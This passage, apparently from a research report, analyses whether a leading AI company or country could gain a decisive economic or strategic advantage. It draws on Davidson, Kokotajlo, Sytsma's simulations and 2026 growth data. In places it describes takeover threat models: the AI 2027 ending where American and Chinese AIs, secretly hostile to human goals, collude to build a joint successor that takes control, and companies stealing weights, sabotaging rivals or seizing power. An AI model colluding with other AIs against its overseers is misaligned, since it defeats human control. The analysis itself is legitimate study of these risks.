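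Theft could erase most of the leader's advantage. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the weights. If a rival stole the weights three months into the takeoff, took a month to get the system working and had as many chips as the leader, it would stay one month behind. At ten times the ordinary pace, the leader would be ahead by ten months of ordinary progress instead of five years.

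The rival would need enough chips to make use of what it stole. Once AI does the research, a company's chips largely determine how many AI researchers it can run. If the leader's research ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a thief running half as fast would fall behind again by five years of ordinary progress each year. A rival with many more chips could overcome a late start. At 20 times the ordinary pace, it would close a five-year gap with the same leader in six months. Doubling the speed may take far more than double the chips, because additional researchers duplicate one another's work and experiments take time.

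A version of Christiano's point about trade applies to how AI companies use their chips. A company that sells its AI can afford more chips, but the chips that serve its customers are not doing research. The leader has to decide how many chips to move from serving customers to research, and a rival with a larger business may be able to move more.

Diminishing returns would make the same lead a smaller advantage. When software efficiency doubles every four months, a company six months ahead has software 2.8 times as efficient as its rival's. If doubling slows to once every two years, a six-month lead gives an advantage of only 19 per cent, even if the rival has copied nothing. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. A year is also too short to show whether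 returns would stay high through a 32-fold gain.

*AI 2027* doesn't end with one company far ahead of the rest. China starts well behind, steals the leading company's weights in early 2027, and is then only a few months behind. In one ending, the leader uses those months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown but could not make it realistic. In the other ending, neither side stops, and the American and Chinese AIs, both secretly hostile to human goals, agree to build chips that run only a joint successor serving them both. That single system ends up in control through a deal between two rivals of comparable strength, even though the takeoff took only about a year.

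## The 2025 analysis of one country or company outgrowing the world

A company with the best AI software still needs factories, machines and raw materials before it can overpower anyone. In an August 2025 essay published by Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the leader in AI could get them just by growing faster than everyone else. If one country eventually produced more than 99 per cent of world output, it could have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. Davidson called the essay speculative and set aside whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

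### Why accelerating growth magnifies a lead

If the American and British economies grew at the same constant rate, the American one would stay about eight times as large. Davidson argued that AGI would change this, because a country could use its output to make more workers. Growth could then become hyperbolic, and the larger country's share of total output would keep rising, as in the earlier case of two rivals that exchange nothing. He acknowledged that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

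In his example, the leader's output is 50 per cent larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, the follower is about 14 years behind. If both economies eventually double every two years and the follower is still 14 years behind, the leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much as the follower, which is more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

Automation alone might not have this effect. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder treated robots and computer chips as goods that replace workers, and calculated that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with no new technology. A country that started two years before an equal rival would produce four times as much, but the ratio would then stay at four unless technology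 also improved. However, Binder expected technology to improve a great deal within a few doublings.

### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson's basic argument assumes that each country grows alone. In practice countries trade, and a group that trades freely grows more like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries, with 75 per cent, could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest by cutting off trade with them.

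He doubted that the United States could bargain its way to more than half of world output. Its 25 per cent share would shrink towards zero if trade stopped, so it could not credibly threaten to stop trading. It has also traded with the world for a century without reaching a majority.

A lead in AI might allow one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to eight for every three, the American share would be about 73 per cent. By the same calculation, China's share would be about two-thirds.

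The comparison with Britain shows that a technological leader can outgrow the rest of the world for a long time, but not that it can come to produce most of the world's output. Britain started very small and, over four centuries, grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else on average. It never produced anywhere near half of world output.

A group of allies could reach a narrow majority without any such rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. The size of the majority matters a lot. The table assumes that the leading bloc stops trading with everyone else, that neither side copies the other, and that growth rates rise in proportion to output.

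| Leader's share at the start | After its output grows 10-fold | After 100-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 73% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A bloc that starts with 51 per cent has to grow about a thousandfold before it dwarfs the others, and natural limits or a war could easily stop it first. A country that starts with 73 per cent nearly dwarfs the others after growing only tenfold.

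### The cost of cutting ties

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these companies know. The leader therefore needs a majority of world output and must also accept a temporary drop in its own output.

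Davidson thought a leader might well accept this loss. If every country's output fell to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. He argued that if output doubled every year, or even every week, growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly instead of falling. Or it could use the threat of leaving to negotiate a deal under which everyone kept trading and its share still rose.

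The recovery could take longer than this suggests, because under hyperbolic growth a smaller economy grows more slowly. In the simple equation behind the table, an economy that had been doubling every year would need four years to recover after shrinking to a third of its size. The losses may also be unequal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost three-quarters of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 43 per cent, and the others would be on course to outgrow it.

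### Copying, and why the factories would be abroad

Davidson found one objection fairly convincing, which is that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. He thought OpenAI had made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of an AI they rent, and take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

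To stop foreigners from copying its technology, a government would have to block many sales that its own companies wanted to make. An American company that sells a robot abroad keeps the profit, but the country loses part of its lead if foreigners learn to build it. Davidson concluded that the leader must be tightly coordinated and work hard to stop copying. He was less certain of this than of any other part of the essay.

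He expected a lot of copying by default because of where the world's factories are. Superintelligent AI in the United States would be most valuable when it had workers, machines and materials to direct, and most of these are in other countries. American companies would therefore compete to sell their AI to, for example, German manufacturers, and the AI would show German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany. A single American seller might keep most of the profit, but if several companies sold such AI, the Germans might keep most of it. The German government could tax the production in either case.

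The United States could ban such sales, but its AI companies would lose a great deal of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson also thought that many Americans would object to excluding other democracies from trade and making everyone poorer. He saw two ways a government might do it anyway. A small group might seize power in a coup and use obedient AIs to control the economy, or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries, extending their existing controls on AI chip exports. He thought the second was probably more likely.

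Industry might also move to whichever country imposes the fewest rules. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a country that waived permits for factories and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. That country need not lead in AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could dominate industry even after losing the race to AGI.

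### Could the winning bloc split?

Members of a bloc that outgrows the world can then use the same strategy against one another. Davidson imagined 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that stops anyone from outgrowing the others.

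He gave four reasons why this might not stop them. The members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split. They might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could use to justify excluding the rest. Or the winner might be a single country, whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away. He found the last two reasons most convincing.

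The answer about government is strong, but it does not help an alliance, which is the case he considered most likely. The United States produces almost exactly half of the allied bloc's output. If it grew slightly faster than its partners, it would soon produce more than half, which is what it would need to outgrow them next. The alliance would then have to rely on a shared belief in democracy to keep the United States from leaving when it had the most to gain by doing so.

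### Does a larger economy bring domination?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Davidson that he had overlooked nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country, because each could answer an attack with nuclear weapons no matter how far behind its economy fell.

Davidson agreed that the essay should have dealt with this. He replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a large technological lead, which would probably let the leader disable its rivals' nuclear forces at some point. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. The conversation with MacAskill includes the claim that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough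 for military dominance. Output takes roughly that long to double at today's pace. But a country that doubles its output by building more of the same factories gets twice as many weapons, not weapons 30 years more advanced. Winter-Levy's examples therefore show that size alone is not enough, and Davidson's answer depends on the leader also having much better technology.

### Making a temporary lead permanent in space

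Even a very large lead might not last, because technology may eventually reach its physical limits and others would then catch up. Davidson thought that a country could prevent this by using its lead to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone who stayed on Earth.

Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better, and it claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead. When other countries match its technology, they still have only 10 per cent of the resources. The leading country has made its share permanent, without increasing it, by claiming resources in proportion to its size.

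Space would help a country become dominant in the first place only if a modest lead let it take nearly everything. Davidson thought this plausible but left the question open. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues for such an advantage with the example of a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors power asteroid mining, which supplies material for more collectors. After four years, the first mover's collecting area has grown about 80-fold. If the first mover invested $500 million, a rival starting at that point would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

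These figures come from the author's own model of technology that does not exist. One reader said today's research is as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. Davidson suggested in the same discussion that Earth might have enough room for growth that a leader would win before space mattered.

A first mover might also stop others from leaving the Earth. Filling orbits with debris looks like a poor way to do this, because Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that rockets could carry better shielding, which would add a large but manageable amount of weight. Other methods may work better. But any of these methods would be an act of aggression, so the country would no longer be winning by growth alone.

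### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson considered whether one company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its research, then keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. By then AI would do nearly all the world's thinking, so the company would control nearly all of it.

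The company would then need more than half of the world's machines, factories and other physical capital. Davidson valued all of this capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines, and overtake everyone else before a rival matched its AI.

He supposed that the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and then had nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with

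$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than the $400 trillion held by everyone else. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. In the same nine months, doubling every two months would produce about $23 trillion. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI was a doubling roughly every year, as in Binder's calculation, and that would produce only $1.7 trillion. Even monthly doubling would fail if everyone else's capital were doubling every year, because it would reach about $670 trillion.

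No industry today comes close to the monthly figure. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts production of robotic arms at about 570,000 a year, after decades of slow growth. Nine doublings would raise that to about 290 million a year. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, since even automated industry would have to start from today's factories and power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours. Nothing in physics therefore rules out very fast copying, although automated industry would also have to make computer chips, which duckweed does not.

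Davidson later added a note saying that his analysis should have considered how good the AI would be just after a software intelligence explosion (the rapid improvement of AI by AI described earlier), rather than when it first reached human level. During that explosion, rivals have worse AI as well as a later start. Once it ends, they can catch up, and if they still own more machines than the company, they will also learn more from building the next ones. The company therefore has to own more machines than its rivals by then, but it will have had better AI and more time to experiment with robots. This correction made a company's success more plausible to him.

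In the comments, he described what might be the most plausible way for a company to outgrow the world. It would start with a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital, and its robots would at first double in number every month. Six monthly doublings would grow that capital to only $16 trillion, so the company would succeed only if doublings soon took much less than a month. He said he would still bet against the company.

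### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too cautious. In the comments on the Forethought essay, he repeated his 2019 point that leaks and copying happen at a human pace. He added that spying would become rarer because AIs would replace the people who know a project's secrets, and a company could more easily stop AIs from leaking. Even a small country might then outgrow the world if it were some months ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

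Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing if both sides have AI. He was imagining the United States getting superintelligence first, China following six months later, and European companies using AI from both. Kokotajlo answered that six months would be an enormous gap. In *AI 2027*, when AI has made software progress 100 times as fast, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. By the time it copied a product, that product would probably be obsolete.

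Davidson largely accepted this for the explosion itself. He estimated that a six-month lead during it might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, all much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected followers to have nearly equal AI once the explosion ended. If robots and factories still had many years of growth ahead, the followers could then catch up.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed mainly about how fast industry would grow. If machines double every year, a country that starts six months earlier than an equal rival will have about 40 per cent more of them. If they double every month, the same head start gives it 64 times as many. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He put the chance that superintelligent AIs could build self-copying nanotechnology in less than three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed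 that it was above 5 per cent. Kokotajlo also argued that six months at 100 times the normal pace would be like a 50-year lead in military technology. Under his own 2021 correction, that holds only if the leader makes nearly all of this progress itself and keeps it private.

The 2025 analysis also returned to the 2019 dispute over trade. Kokotajlo described a company that keeps its best AI and machines in house and sells only the second best. It would spend the income on materials and labour for its own robot economy until it no longer needed customers. Others could not use their money to catch up, because the company would refuse to sell them anything that would help.

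Davidson replied that the company would need partners, who could demand a large share of the gains. ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the company in second place. Kokotajlo suggested hacking ASML, buying it, bribing its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such companies keep important information on offline machines and in their employees' heads. Going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML had built up its factories from years of their output. He thought some companies in other parts of the chip industry were more like TSMC, in a weaker position than ASML but still hard to replace.

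This seems right if the leader is only a few months ahead, since a long delay could use up its whole advantage. The argument is much weaker if ASML has no rival project to wait for. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage every other project and remain the only one with superintelligence for years. Such a company could dictate terms to its suppliers, but it would have attacked its rivals, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene before it had an industrial base to defend itself.

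## A 2026 economic model of when early leads become permanent

Davidson argued in the Forethought essay that a leader could outgrow the world, but this depends on how fast followers copy the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled growth and copying together to test whether the leader's growth outpaces copying by followers. Tobias Sytsma is an economist at RAND, an American research organisation known mainly for security policy. His model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and he ran it 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

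### Economic and strategic advantage

Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depends on how much power someone has, while Sytsma's concept depends on whether the gap is growing. A country only 10 per cent richer than its rival could have a decisive economic advantage if the gap was bound to keep growing, but even a country ten times richer would not have one if its rival was catching up.

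Sytsma presents the idea as a middle way between two camps. One expects a leader to reach technology that nobody can match, as Bostrom described, while the other expects imitation to wear down every lead as long as progress is continuous. He takes from Kokotajlo's 2019 post the possibility of gradual progress still producing a decisive lead, and from Davidson the possibility of growth alone producing one.

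He does not claim that a richer bloc could force others to obey it. A decisive strategic advantage might produce an economic one, but he leaves open whether an economic advantage could produce a strategic one. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives one reason to doubt that it could. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might be unworkable if AGI cost more than other ways of doing the same job. Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt, as Winter-Levy pointed out to Davidson.

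"Permanent" is also a strong word for what the model shows. Sytsma calls falling behind "essentially permanent" in his introduction, but accepts in his conclusion that a follower could in principle still contest the lead. In the equations, copying closes the same share of the gap each year, however large the gap is. Sytsma notes that if this share rose as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

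### How the gaps change

The model tracks the gaps between the two blocs in technology quality (*x*), in deployment (*z*), which is how much work AI does in the economy, and in the hardware that runs AI (*h*). When investment is slow, it also tracks a gap in ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 about 100 times as much.

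The leader begins with a temporary head start that pushes all three gaps up. After the head start has faded, they change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *λ*₁ × *x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *λ*₂ × *z* + *ρ* × *x* − *τ* × (any excess of *z* over *h*)

d*h*/d*t* = *λ*₃ × *h* + *μ* × *y*

Here *y* is the gap in income per person. The coefficients are unrelated to the *λ* and *β* in the earlier equations for research.

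| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*₁ | How fast the quality gap closes through copying (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ*₂ | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*₃ | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much a bloc improves its AI by using it | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
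| *μ* | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The simplest case has plenty of hardware, so only *x* and *z* matter. Suppose both gaps are 0.5 and both close at a rate of 20 per cent a year (*λ*₁ = *λ*₂ = −0.2). Copying then reduces the quality gap by 0.10 a year. If *β* is 0.1, what the leader learns from using its AI adds back 0.05, so the gap shrinks. If *β* is 0.3, it adds 0.15 and the gap grows. The deployment gap behaves in the same way if *ρ* equals *β*. If capital also adjusts quickly, *y* is simply *x* + *z*, and the leader's income changes like this:

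| *β* and *ρ* | Leader's income at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 times the follower's | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 15 times | 1,600 times |

When *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both negative, the gaps widen if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ (0.04 in this example). This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the original lead. Even a tiny lead grows without limit if the feedback is strong enough, though a larger one reaches any given ratio sooner. Bostrom compared the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff, whereas in Sytsma's model even a short lead can decide the outcome if it has decades to grow.

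### Capital and hardware

Sytsma considers four cases, depending on whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. In the example above, capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful.

If capital adjusts slowly, a better-equipped leader takes longer to build the factories it needs to make full use of its technology. With quality and deployment gaps that add up to 1, its income is at first only twice the follower's, instead of 2.7 times. If 10 per cent of capital wears out each year, it takes about ten years for half of the remaining gap in capital to open. When hardware is plentiful, this delay gives the follower time, but it doesn't change whether the gaps in technology and deployment close.

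Scarce hardware has a larger effect. The leader can use only as much AI as its chips and power stations can run, which limits the feedback between use and quality. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, use more AI, improve it faster and become richer still. With fast capital and a negative *λ*₁, this loop widens the gaps if *β* × *μ* is greater than *λ*₁ × (*λ*₃ + *μ*). A shortage that slows the leader at first can later protect its lead, because the follower is too poor to match the leader's investment.

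This seems to require heavy investment. Sytsma treats his range for *μ* as equivalent to spending an extra 0.3 to 10 per cent of output on AI infrastructure each year, with the upper end comparable to wartime mobilisation. If the quality and hardware gaps both close at 20 per cent a year and *β* is 0.5, the gaps widen only when *μ* is above about 0.057, or nearly 6 per cent of output. Even with *β* at its maximum, the threshold is above 3 per cent. By his figures, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4 per cent of output.

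When capital adjusts slowly and hardware is scarce, all these delays operate together. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more use, which improves the technology, while capital is still catching up. The lead can still grow without limit if the whole loop is strong enough.

### With and without an intelligence explosion

Leads can therefore diverge in two ways. The first is self-reinforcing AI progress. If *λ*₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, and the quality gap grows even if *β* is zero. The second is accumulation through deployment and reinvestment, which can widen the gap even though the follower constantly copies the leader's technology. Sytsma's main theoretical finding is that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage.

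The "not necessary" half of the claim is more informative. In one of his scenarios, AI is no more productive than a person and all three gaps close quickly on their own, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. Over 20 years, the leader's income pulls away about as far as in his intelligence-explosion scenario. His shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, applies the point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model appeared in January 2025 to match American models at a fraction of the cost. A company that matches a rival's model still lacks the rival's data centres and customers.

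The "sufficient" half is nearly true by definition. *λ*₁ measures how strongly the quality gap reinforces itself after accounting for copying. If AI research accelerated rapidly in both blocs and every discovery leaked within weeks, *λ*₁ would be negative, and Sytsma would say that run had no intelligence explosion. His result holds only for an explosion whose gains the leader can keep, which is the condition Kokotajlo reached in 2021.

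### What happened in 4,000 runs

Most of the coefficients are unknown, so Sytsma drew each one at random from its range. He also varied the size of the head start and its duration (3, 6, 12 or 24 months), and ran 500 simulations for each combination of head start and capital speed. The largest head start would by itself make the leader about seven times as good as the follower in each area after two years.

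The gaps were on course to close in only 20 to 24 per cent of runs, whatever the length of the head start. In the rest they were widening, though not always fast enough to reach 100-fold within 20 years. The table gives the share of runs in which they did.

| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

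A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's, on average. If the follower's income grew by 3 per cent a year, the leader's would double in under three years. If growth were steady, such a gap could open during what Christiano calls a slow takeoff. However, the gap is in income per person, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If the United States were the leader and China the follower, total American income would be about 24 times China's.

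Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 had a positive *λ*₁. Another 80 got there mainly by reinvesting in hardware, and the other two through the feedback between deployment and quality. According to the summary, the median run took about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one, and the fastest took about three years.

According to the summary, pure deployment runs are nearly absent because they need very narrow conditions. The hardest condition to meet seems to be having enough hardware. For random values from Sytsma's ranges, *β* × *ρ* exceeds *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ in about 86 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, so most of these leaders would pull away if they had enough hardware. But rising deployment soon uses up what they have.

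### Why half the runs is not a 50 per cent chance

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. About 62 per cent of his range for *λ*₁ is above zero, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had an intelligence explosion regardless of the economic assumptions. About 78 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. If a positive *λ*₁ had a 10 per cent chance instead, the same simulations would give an overall figure of about 13 per cent, which still relies on all his other ranges.

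The top of the range is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts from software efficiency doubling every six months, which is growth of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. He supposes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for quality, and that a quarter of the difference survives copying:

1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53

This means the gap grows by 0.53 a year. But *λ*₁ multiplies the existing gap, so a value of about 0.5 matches the calculation only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Once it is 50 times as good, the same *λ*₁ widens the gap by nearly 2 a year, almost four times the calculated rate. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower automated its own six months later, most of the leader's extra growth should disappear, but in the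 simulations it continues for 20 years.

### Copying at the old speed

Sytsma cites Kokotajlo's 2019 post but not the 2021 correction. His model avoids the original mistake because it measures leads as ratios instead of years. A quality gap of 0.5 means the leader's technology is 65 per cent better, no matter how quickly the follower could catch up.

The model assumes that copying stays at its historical pace, however fast progress becomes. Sytsma bases the negative part of the range for *λ*₁ on studies in which research loses about 15 per cent of its value each year, and doubles that rate for the fastest case. A quality gap then takes at least 2.3 years to halve by copying alone. This assumption is similar to Kokotajlo's view that leaks happen at a human pace. Davidson objected that a follower with good AI should copy faster too.

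In another model, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studied how long a country that paused its AI development would stay ahead of a rival that didn't. In his example, AI speeds up research greatly as it improves, but a follower six months behind still closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month by copying. The gap would halve in about six and a half months, a rate of roughly −1.28 a year on Sytsma's scale.

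At that rate, with *λ*₂ still at −0.2, *β* × *ρ* would have to exceed about 0.26 instead of 0.04. About 83 per cent of random pairs of *β* and *ρ* from Sytsma's ranges pass the lower threshold, and about 40 per cent the higher one. The route through hardware is affected more, and fails even with *β* and *μ* at their maximum values if the hardware gap closes at 20 per cent a year. These results count against the summary's claim that reinvestment can entrench a leader even when technology spreads relatively freely.

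Gan derived the 10.6 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project's guesses about how far behind a follower would be and how long catching up would take, not from measurements. His capability index also differs from Sytsma's quality gap. Even so, his figure is a reason to test much faster copying than Sytsma allowed.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had ended in a 100-fold gap, letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with other measures that slow the leader's efforts to do research and build new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

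| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it still delayed it by an average of about 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and about 6.9 years without one. The figures for runs without an explosion come from only about 80 simulations.

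The policies do little against an intelligence explosion largely because of the strength Sytsma assumed for them. Strong denial lowers *λ*₁ by 0.06, while the average positive value in his range is 0.25. Lowering *λ*₁ from 0.25 to 0.19 lengthens the doubling time of a quality gap that grows only through self-reinforcement from 2.8 years to 3.6. A policy that cut off most of the leader's chips might do far more.

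Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began early enough, and half as often if it waited for a fivefold gap. Without one, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, so the case for haste is weaker. The model also leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person would impose such controls. The follower or its allies would need to control something the leader could not do without.

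### Human work and single companies

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so a bloc can always produce more by running more AI. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that decisive advantages can still occur, but considers only cases in which people and AI can substitute for each other fairly easily. The appendix does not cover the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, where people remain essential for some tasks.

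The same formula shows the effect of such tasks. Suppose a country's AI is initially worth as much labour as its people, and the amount of AI then grows 100-fold. If AI can replace people perfectly, the country's effective labour rises about 50-fold. If AI and people are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), effective labour only doubles, and adding still more AI barely raises it. The leader could still pull ahead through better technology, which raises the output of people and AI alike, but having more AI than its rival would help it much less.

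The model has no third countries, alliances or trade in goods, so the follower cannot buy the leader's products or find partners to make up for its smaller economy. Sytsma also assumes that each bloc's AI does what its owners want.

The results apply least well to a single company. Sytsma's blocs start as equals, each with its own chips, factories and workers, and each can reinvest a share of an entire economy's income. A company that starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income and increases its income 100-fold relative to everyone else's still has about a thousandth of the total. It might use that lead to gain control of a state, but Sytsma's equations don't include that process.

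## What AI leads and economic growth look like in 2026

Sytsma had to guess how large a leader's head start would be and how fast followers would copy the leader. By late 2026, researchers could measure something similar for the companies building the most advanced AI. The leads they found predate any takeoff in world output, so they can't show how a leader would fare during one. But several predictions made in 2019 about the approach to a takeoff can now be tested.

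### World output

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). At 3.1 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Christiano's four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times as fast. War in the Middle East explains little of the difference, since the IMF estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced 2026 growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

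A slow takeoff is still possible, but growth would have to pick up soon and not too abruptly. If the IMF's growth forecast for 2027 is right and the growth rate then doubles every year, to 6.8 per cent in 2028 and 13.6 per cent in 2029, the first four-year doubling would end in the middle of 2031, a few months before the first one-year doubling began. If the growth rate tripled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin early in 2030, before any four-year doubling was complete, so the takeoff would be fast.

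AI already affects the growth figures, mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. The IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Income from AI is still small by comparison. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, which is less than 0.1 per cent of world output.

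There is also no sign yet that the country leading in AI is outgrowing the others. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 per cent in 2026 and China's by 4.5 per cent. The United States has the best AI models, but its share of world output is shrinking slightly. Davidson's argument was about growth after AI can replace most workers, so these figures don't contradict it.

### Has takeoff begun?

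In late 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, people argued online about whether a takeoff had already begun. One quoted Christiano's definition and wrote that a slow takeoff was in its early stages. Another expected a fast takeoff by the same definition, and thought recent progress made one more likely because it seemed to bring superintelligence closer.

A third commenter thought it could go either way, and used Nvidia's market value as a very loose proxy for the wealth AI was creating. If that value kept doubling or tripling every year, a four-year doubling would come just before the first one-year doubling. If it quadrupled every year, there would be no four-year doubling first. The commenter suspected the calculation was wrong, but it roughly agrees with the earlier example of an automated sector inside an ordinary economy, where the threshold was also roughly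 tripling each year. The proxy is weaker than the calculation, because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not what the economy produces now.

In a later discussion, one participant argued that takeoff had begun under conditions that older models did not describe. In those models, takeoff was the time between AGI and superintelligence, but real systems were better than most people at some tasks, worse at others, and already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Another participant objected that Christiano's prediction was about the state of the world when the most powerful AI arrives, and the world was clearly not transformed yet. If takeoff had begun, or if superintelligence was only a few years away, Christiano would call it a fast takeoff.

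The objection still holds at the end of 2026. AI has improved enormously since that exchange, while world economic growth is about the same. But growth of 3 per cent is consistent with both a fast takeoff soon and a slow one several years away, so it is not yet evidence for either side.

### Leads between companies

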